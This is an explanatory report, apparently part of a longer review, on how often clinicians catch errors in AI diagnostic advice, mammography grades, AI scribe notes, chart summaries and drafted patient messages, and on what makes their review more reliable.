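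Part of this may be because readers called back fewer women the second time, which would also make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the software's effect from the order. Eye tracking showed readers looking less actively at the cancers the software had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain by itself why they found roughly half as many.

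*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the second experiment with a comparison, and it tested diagnosis. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held a total of 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened. In 140 consultations, the assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it still produced suggestions for the researchers but hid them from the doctor.

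The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260, largely because the researchers had picked difficult cases. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion put the same diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, after statistical adjustment. Doctors who could not see the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. The best estimate of automation bias is therefore the difference, about 17 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase.

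AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a third study, in which a group in Milan shifted 30% of the software's grades by one category and had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the radiologists saw the altered grade first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they graded the mammogram first and then saw the altered grade, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%. The researchers note that the error rate they introduced was far above that of a product in use, and that half of the mammograms showed cancer. They present the result as showing the direction of the effect, and a study of six readers could hardly support a stronger claim.

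### Faulty advice in words

An LLM's wrong answers can be as well written as its right ones, and a 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice as the model wrote it. The other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

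Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages include the three cases in which the advice was fine. If physicians in the second group did as well on those as the first group, they got the diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the flawed cases. They would then have caught most of the errors, or avoided them by not looking at the advice, but they had recent training and about twelve minutes a case, which is more than a busy clinic offers. A follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display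 that raised scores by 7.6 points. It also planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Because researchers wrote the errors in both trials, neither can show whether the mistakes a newer model makes by itself are easier or harder to spot.

Training in the specialty may protect doctors more than training in AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 written descriptions of breast cases, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of the chance of cancer. Every resident saw some estimates that fitted the case and some that the researchers had made misleading. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose the right management 90.7% of the time with sound estimates and 89.3% with misleading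 ones. The ten junior residents' rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For cancers, it fell from 92% with sound estimates to 48% when the estimate understated the risk.

The advanced residents had a fairly easy task, because the misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by a median of 41 percentage points and the cases already described the images in words. ChatGPT wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them, so there were no biopsies to confirm the correct answers. The junior residents' result should still concern any hospital that leaves the review to its most junior doctor on duty.

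The table sets out the experiments that compared wrong advice with something else.

| Reviewers | Where the software was wrong | Measure | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | Correct grade | 80–82% with sound advice | 20–46% |
| 10 NHS screening readers | 28 of 60 mammograms | Cancers found, among those the software missed | 71% without AI | 39% |
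| 13 family doctors | 98 of 260 consultations | First diagnosis differed from the software's wrong one | 61% without AI | 44% |
| 44 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Correct leading diagnosis, over all six cases | 90.5% with sound advice | 76.1% |
| 20 radiology residents | About half of the cases | Correct management | 84.0% with sound advice | 67.3% |

The results are too different in kind to average, but they all show clinicians following some incorrect AI recommendations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. It also reports that pathologists followed a deep-learning assistant's wrong suggestions on hard cases, although the assistant improved their work overall.

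### What correct advice adds

Most advice from a good tool is right, and clinicians gain from following it. In the Madrid trial, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. When the main suggestion was right, doctors who saw it put that diagnosis first about 82% of the time, compared with 64% for doctors who didn't. The gain from right suggestions was about as large as the loss from wrong ones, so the assistant helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as an affiliation, and doctors in both groups could not use their normal reference sources.

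The benefit was largest for the hardest quarter of the cases, at 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, doctors did 8 points worse with the assistant. This drop may not mean that AI distracts doctors from simple problems, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that the unaided doctors got right. Some of those doctors were lucky, so a second group would probably have done a little worse on the same cases with or without AI. The same effect exaggerates the gain on the hard cases.

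Physicians will also change decisions they have already made. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four questions, saw or requested advice from GPT-4 after each, and could then revise the answer. Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient. Initially, only 12% of the physicians correctly chose aspirin and the emergency department on the first question, while most wanted a stress test within two or three days.

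This trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it measured physicians' willingness to accept AI advice but not their judgement about when to accept it. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. A more worrying finding than the headline result is that ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test when the researchers ran the same case again in May 2024. Physicians as open to persuasion as these would then have received advice supporting the mistake that 62% of them had already made.

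Doctors also often fail to act on correct AI advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments to check 20 chest X-rays for a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). The doctors then saw each image again with the software's marks, which were always correct. On 339 occasions, a doctor had first said there was no pneumothorax when a subtle one was present. After seeing the mark, the doctor ordered a CT scan on 211 of those occasions (62.2%) but not on the other 128. The exact share is doubtful because these are answers to an online survey, and the questions before and after the mark differed slightly.

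The gap was wider in an earlier trial of diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that giving 50 physicians access to an LLM did not significantly change how well they diagnosed written cases. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% with ordinary resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used ordinary resources. Some physicians must have disregarded good answers or never asked the question that would have produced one.

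In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested correct and incorrect AI support in a simulation with 223 health professionals. They report that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below what participants achieved unaided. The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

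### What large screening programmes show

If readers regularly missed the cancers that software overlooked, some of those cancers should surface later. The Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which had already reported more cancers found with less reading, also tracked how many women developed cancer between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The difference in later cancers could be chance, and the trial can't rule out an increase of up to 18%, but it does rule out anything like the collapse in the NHS eye-tracking study.

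Both results can be true. The trial measured software and readers together, so readers might have missed most of the cancers that the software overlooked, while the software found enough extra cancers to more than make up for them. The women screened would still benefit, but the result would be poor evidence that review catches errors. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

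In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, an AI system read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital as a third reader alongside two radiologists. When any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed whether to call her back. They called back 14.2% of women whom only a radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. DOTmed reports that they called back 38.6% of women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists.

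Radiologists were usually right to dismiss warnings that came only from the AI, because most were false alarms. But 22% of the few women recalled after such a warning had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a warning from only one radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, radiologists recalled 46 and found about ten cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. Some of the 954 women they sent home after an AI warning probably had cancer too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI raised detection by 4%, and that the researchers think radiologists' distrust may hide part of the software's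 benefit.

Evidence from other settings is mostly favourable. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reran the screening of 50,000 NHS women and found that replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two human readers, within a 5% margin, once people had settled the disagreements. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) found that AI support helped the weaker readers most. A July 2026 study led by a scientist at DeepHealth, which sells such software, found that general radiologists called back 10.4% of women when using it, compared with 9.06% without it, and that 3.89% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 3.38%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Together, these rates imply about four cancers found per 1,000 women screened instead of three.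 In colonoscopy, Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks polyps raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Computer-aided detection, an older generation of mammography software, also looked good before US hospitals adopted it widely. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit, and partly attributes this to how radiologists read alongside the software. Today's systems are much more accurate and have passed randomized trials, which the older ones did not undergo. But a trial tests one way of organising the reading, and a hospital that buys the same product may organise it differently, so its results may differ.

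### A thousand recommendations

If a tool made 50 wrong recommendations and clinicians caught errors at the rates in the 2023 experiment, they would miss between 27 and 40 of them, depending on their experience.

| Reader | Wrong recommendations corrected (of 50) | Wrong recommendations left standing | Right recommendations made worse (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 10 | 40 | 193 |
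| Moderately experienced | 12 | 38 | 178 |
| Very experienced | 23 | 27 | 168 |

The last column shows why these figures shouldn't be treated as a forecast. The radiologists in the experiment departed from a correct grade about a fifth of the time. At that rate in practice, review would correct at most 23 mistakes and introduce more than 160, and hospitals would do better to forbid it, which is implausible. Most of those departures probably occurred because the test set required an exact grade, and the same strictness affects the column of errors left standing.

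Other differences also affect the count of 27 to 40. Some raise it and others lower it. A recommendation on a drug dose may be easier to check than a mammogram. In a clinic, a pharmacist or the patient may later notice a mistake the clinician missed, so a missed error does not always cause harm. But the radiologists could see the whole mammogram, while the doctor in the penicillin case had a correct guideline and a summary that didn't mention the allergy, which was recorded in a letter nobody opened. No experiment described here hid the evidence like that, and a clinician who cannot see the evidence will catch fewer errors than these rates suggest.

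The illustration also assumes that readers catch the same share of errors when 5% of the advice is wrong as when 30% is.

### When errors become rare

Several of these trials used advice from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now generations old, and a current model would get fewer of the same cases wrong. But in the experiments in the table, the software was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that counted, and none of them tested an error rate of 5% or 1%.

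The main obstacle to measuring how often clinicians catch AI errors is the sample size required. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms with software that is wrong 2% of the time will see one error on average. To observe how readers respond to 200 errors, researchers would need about 10,000 readings, and they would have to know the right answer for each.

The closest thing to evidence from practice is an old study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease. The study examined heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught about three-quarters of the errors, far more than in most of the experiments, but accepted the wrong label in the rest, and one patient in ten received drugs they did not need. This may be close to the best that review can do, because a doctor can check a heart tracing for this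 condition in seconds and the software was known to make the mistake.

In breast screening, AI false alarms are common and missed cancers are rare. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a population study in which an AI system was almost never wrong when it called a mammogram clear, but would have called back nearly twice as many women as radiologists did. A radiologist who uses such a system gets daily practice at rejecting false marks and almost none at spotting missed cancers. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, the radiologist will meet a missed cancer about once in every 2,000 mammograms. The Stockholm radiologists rejected 95% of the warnings that only the AI raised, while the NHS readers found 39% of the cancers their software had missed. The studies differ in other ways, but one would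 expect this pattern from the difference in practice. Psychologists have also found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see, since an improving model presumably stops making obvious mistakes first. The Madrid doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as the hidden assistant nearly 40% of the time, so the model's hardest cases were often theirs too. The size of the error also seems to matter. Advanced residents ignored risk estimates that were wildly off, while in 30% of cases even the most experienced radiologists in the Milan study followed a grade that was off by one step. Those were different tasks, and nobody has varied the size of the error within a single experiment of this kind, so the effect of error size is a plausible guess with little evidence behind it.

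A more accurate model can expose fewer patients to mistakes even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians catch 23 (46%), 27 errors remain. If only ten are wrong and clinicians catch two (20%), eight remain.

However, the harm that review can do matters more as the tool becomes more accurate. In the second case, a clinician who wrongly overrides two of the 990 correct recommendations cancels out the two good catches, if the mistakes are equally serious. The Turkish doctors resisted correct warnings 38% of the time. A clinician reviewing a very accurate tool has to be right about nearly every disagreement, and the 2024 trial in which the model outscored the physicians suggests that this was already difficult with GPT-4.

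Catching errors also depends on skills that clinicians may lose. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors began routinely using polyp-marking software. The share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. If the drop reflects lost skill, the doctors were becoming less able to find polyps that the software missed.

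## How often do clinicians catch errors in AI-written summaries, notes and messages?

In the best-known experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. In a small study of AI summaries, clinicians who were looking for missing information found about half of it. No comparable figure appears to exist for ordinary practice, where clinicians have less time and nobody has told them to look for mistakes.

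The risk to patients also depends on how often the text contains an error and how often a missed error could cause harm. Researchers know most about error rates, although the editorial *AI Scribes* points out that early work on ambient scribes focused on the time they save.

### How often the text is wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The doctors graded 356 of the drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have written down, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed a real remark.

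These are only the errors the doctors noticed when they graded the notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later. If a doctor had also forgotten what the scribe left out, the omission wasn't counted, so the true omission rate is probably higher than 18%.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided this problem by working from transcripts. They ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 31.3% of notes still had at least one error. The figure falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are not counted, since a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have to guess them. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes, close to the UC Davis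 figure.

That count depends heavily on how strict the judge is. When the researchers re-examined a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples agreed with nearly all the errors the models had kept, but they also thought every possible error the models had rejected in those samples was real. Fox's company, Composo, sells evaluations of AI systems but made none of the scribes.

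There is less evidence on chart summaries, which are closer to the sixty-page record in the penicillin case. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors at UC San Diego to try a summary tool built into the Epic record system. In free-text comments on 147 summaries, the doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. The tool used the original 2023 version of GPT-4, which could process only about 6,000 words at a time, including the summary. Unlike current models, it could not have processed a sixty-page record, but many of the missing facts were in notes it had processed.

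| Text | Sample | Who judged | Omissions | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe notes, UC Davis | 356 notes | The doctor who saw the patient | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Scribe notes, three products | 565 notes | AI models; clinicians checked samples | 15.4% of notes | 29% of all errors were additions |
| Emergency department summaries | 100 visits | Reviewers comparing them with the doctor's note | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
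| Experimental notes from transcripts | 12,999 sentences | 50 doctors | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Chart summaries, UC San Diego | 147 summaries with comments | 10 doctors | 46 comments | 5 comments |

The emergency department rates come from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, as reported by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *CARE*. They are much higher than the 1.47% in the fourth row, largely because they count summaries with errors, while the 1.47% counts invented sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being invented, and errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. A company's rate per sentence and a hospital's rate per note could therefore differ widely for the same product.

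Omissions usually outnumber inventions, but not always. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), residents read scripted visits to two AI scribes and checked the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 invented or distorted statements, ten of them major, and one omission at a Japanese hospital. Part of the difference comes from how omissions are counted. A doctor might count every detail they would have liked to see, while Fox's models discarded omissions they classified as trivial.

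Clinicians' own writing also contains errors. In the earlier study of simulated general-practice records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found inaccuracies on 11 occasions in AI-written summaries and on 12 in those written by clinicians. A high error rate in AI text is therefore a reason to check it, but does not by itself show that patients were safer without it.

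### Planted errors in messages to patients

Joshua Biro also led the main experiment on detection. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained a serious mistake:

- a wrongly spelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
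- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with errors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, although the symptoms were in the patient's message.

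Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited each draft and still sent the error. Doctors can therefore miss an error even when they read a draft closely enough to improve it.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes writing alone. Some might have thought the child had a stomach bug anyway, but few would have misspelled the drug in the same way. The doctors also knew that the patients were fictitious, which may have made them less careful. But nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty, which should have made attentive readers more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

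Under California's rule on AI-written messages, a clinic could have sent all of these replies without a disclaimer, because a doctor had reviewed them.

There are fewer figures for how often message drafts are wrong in real use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test in which GPT-4 recognised 76% of the messages that parents had written from teenagers' accounts. A doctor can catch the ones it missed by reading the original message. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations, in which AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

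### Looking for what a summary leaves out

The closest test of how well clinicians find omissions in summaries is a small part of a study by Bedi and colleagues, which mainly tested software that flags likely errors. Three clinicians did 38 reviews without the software. In each review, they saw the source document and an AI summary side by side, marked any important content that was missing, and edited the summary.

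The three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They also removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that had no support in the source, so in this study they were no better at dealing with invented facts than with missing ones.

The study's 50.4% is probably higher than clinicians would achieve in a clinic, because they were asked to look for omissions, had the source open and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million visits in which clinicians spent just over five minutes on a patient's whole chart. Clinicians will not check a summary this way if it takes longer than reading the chart does now.

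The figure also depends on what counts as an omission, and the study used another AI model, GPT-5, to determine that. Clinicians who labelled some of the documents did not fully agree with GPT-5's labels or with each other. The reviewers marked about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those were on GPT-5's list. Some of the rest may have been real gaps that GPT-5 classed as unimportant. All three reviewers were also co-authors of the paper.

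A second paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), gathers the very few published figures on how well people detect omissions. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of words that researchers had deleted from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. An allergy missing from a summary is harder to notice, because the summary still reads normally, whereas a sentence with a missing word often reads oddly.

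Fox's group also points out that the doctors in the message experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This seems to conflict with the common view, also found in Biro's scribe paper, that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to recall the missing fact instead of recognising something wrong on the page. But the omissions in the message experiment were failures to respond to symptoms described in the patient's message, so the doctors did not need to recall anything. The result therefore does not show how often doctors catch omissions when the missing fact is somewhere they have not looked.

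### Drafts change what clinicians write

An AI draft can influence a doctor's reply even when it contains no errors. In a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, doctors answered 100 invented patient queries with and without drafts from GPT-4. Replies written with a draft were closer in length and content to the draft than to replies written without one. The drafts gave more background information but were weaker at telling patients what to do, and the researchers concluded that clinicians needed to add instructions, according to TechTarget.

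If a patient writes about new swelling in one leg, a doctor replying without a draft might write, "Please go to the emergency department today. This could be a clot." If the same doctor started from an AI draft with three accurate paragraphs on the causes of swelling, they might add that instruction at the end, where a worried patient is less likely to act on it. A count of factual errors would not detect this problem, because every sentence in the longer reply would be true.

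The drafts also tend to leave out follow-up questions, which could have a similar effect. A doctor who would have asked "Is the leg hot or painful?" may not notice that the question is missing from the draft.

The evidence on notes and summaries is mostly opinion. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, clinicians worried in interviews that an AI summary might anchor their reasoning. According to Healthcare Innovation, Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that a summary's length, organisation and tone could influence a clinician's decisions. Both concerns are plausible, but neither group measured the effect.

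### What edit rates can and cannot show

Often a hospital's only measure of review is how much clinicians change the draft. At UC Davis, the AI scribe's vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

A note may go unedited because nobody read it or because it was right. The same doctors found no fault in 68% of the drafts they graded but edited about 85% of notes, so many of the changes must have been matters of style. In the message experiment, too, many doctors changed a draft without correcting its error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* adds that edit totals for a whole note do not show which content changed.

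A fall in editing over time is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the software has improved, that doctors have got used to its style, or that they have stopped reading the drafts. To tell these apart, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits.

Edit rates are more useful as a warning about individual cases. If a doctor signs 200 notes in a row without changing a word, someone should check a few of them.

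*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The pilots don't show that clinicians catch more errors in practice than in the experiment, where 35–45% sent faulty drafts unchanged. Clinicians in the pilots could ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, and nobody planted errors to see whether their edits removed them.

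None of this field evidence shows how long clinicians spend reading a draft before they sign it. Many hospitals could probably measure this, because record systems log when a user opens and signs a document. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

Audits that compare clinicians with a stricter checker could help show how often clinicians miss errors. Fox's census paper describes one by a scribe vendor, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The two totals alone are not enough to tell whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software flagged things that did not matter.

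### How many missed errors could hurt someone

Most errors at UC Davis were mild or moderate. The doctors rated the harm each error could cause if uncorrected from 0 to 5, and gave 119 of the 142 errors (83.8%) a score of 1 to 3. Nineteen of the 356 notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, such as a wrong drug dose in the plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. For the emergency department summaries, reviewers rated the errors' potential for harm as low on average, which does not rule out a few dangerous ones.

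Other researchers have found larger shares of serious errors, partly because they used different definitions. In the census by Fox and colleagues, 476 of the 617 findings graded for severity were critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or affect safety. But the researchers had already removed errors they considered trivial, and some findings described the same error. In the study of 12,999 sentences, doctors classed 44% of the invented statements as capable of affecting diagnosis or treatment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports that they intended to be clinically significant, but radiologists reading the reports judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. Any figure for dangerous errors is an estimate if experts disagree this much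 about which errors matter.

If 53 of every 1,000 notes contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, and clinicians miss two-thirds of them, as in the message experiment, roughly 35 notes with a serious error would enter patients' records. The true number could be much lower, since doctors checking notes on their own consultations remember the visit and might do better than doctors answering a stranger's message. It could also be higher, because the 53 includes only errors that the doctors noticed when asked to look. It is unknown how many of the 35 would lead to harm, since somebody would have to act on the error before anyone noticed it.

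### How far this bears on the dropped allergy

In Fox's census, the largest group of AI scribe errors concerned allergies and medicines, with about 47 errors across 33 of the 142 consultations. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note recorded a new prescription and nothing about allergies. In another the patient's answer was inaudible, and the note stated a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead clinicians to withhold aspirin if the patient had a heart attack. In a test with simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

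These errors were in notes of a conversation the doctor had just had, whereas the allergy in the penicillin case was in an old hospital letter that the doctor had never read. The UC San Diego study is closer to that case because its summaries left out facts that were in the patients' notes, but it doesn't show whether a busy doctor would notice. Bedi's reviewers did have to find missing facts, but they had the source in front of them and more than ten minutes, while the doctor in the penicillin case had two.

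Hardly anyone has tested whether clinicians catch omissions in AI-written record summaries, although these summaries are among the fastest-growing uses of AI in US practices and mostly fall outside device regulation. A planned study, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, will have treating doctors log errors in AI-written discharge documents, including allergy errors and omissions, so it will count only the errors those doctors notice.

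Researchers could test without much difficulty whether clinicians notice an omission from an AI-written summary. Clinicians would see a series of patients played by actors, each with a long record, in appointments of normal length. One patient would have had a severe reaction to penicillin, recorded only in an old letter, and would now have an infection usually treated with penicillin. The researchers would randomly assign each clinician to one of three versions of that patient's file: the record alone, the record with an accurate summary, or the record with a summary that omits the allergy. All the other summaries would be correct, so that clinicians would not become suspicious. The actor would mention the reaction only if asked.

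The main result would be the share of clinicians in each group who prescribed penicillin. The group with the record alone would give the baseline, because some doctors would miss the letter even without AI. If 15% of that group and 30% of the group with the faulty summary prescribed it, the study would need about 120 clinicians per group to detect the difference reliably. Logs would show who opened the letter, and recordings would show who asked about allergies.

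The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a fact the clinician could learn only from the record, not from the patient, such as a shadow on an old scan that nobody followed up.

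## What makes clinician review more reliable, and when could it be dropped?

No remedy that researchers have tested reliably stops clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Explanations help a little when the software is right and hardly at all when it is wrong. Clinicians who commit to a view before seeing the software's advice rely on it less, even when it is right. A more promising arrangement is for the clinician to decide and the software to check the decision. The evidence on dropping review altogether covers only narrow tasks, such as eye screening for people with diabetes. Utah is now testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

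### Explanations

The best-known test of explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Sound AI advice raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a coloured patch marked the part of the X-ray that led to the result.

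The researchers also built a biased version, which for example rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The patches often covered areas irrelevant to the disease, which gave the clinicians a reason to reject the advice. Most didn't act on that reason, perhaps because a patch shows which area affected the software's output but not how.

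Later work on images supports this. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues note that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

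Written explanations may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats, and radiologists did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. But a good argument could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* doesn't test this, because its participants saw only correct advice.

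### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's, the software can't shape that first opinion. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a supervision model in which trainees do this, but they present it as a framework, not a tested remedy.

Having clinicians record their own answer before seeing the AI's has had mixed results. In the Milan mammography study, grading the image first made radiologists hardly less likely to follow a wrong grade from the AI. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording the answer did not make them slower.

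*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a clearer benefit among 199 members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own choice before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that introduced one could expect complaints from clinicians.

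Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output suits a scan or a diagnosis, where they have the evidence themselves, but it doesn't help when the AI summarizes a record they haven't read.

### Uncertainty, source links and training

Showing the software's uncertainty can help clinicians, depending on how it is displayed. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) tested several displays on about 300 readers. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the software gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, but there was no similar gain when it gave only the probability that the growth was malignant. When the researchers made the software's advice wrong, it misled readers at every level of experience, including experts.

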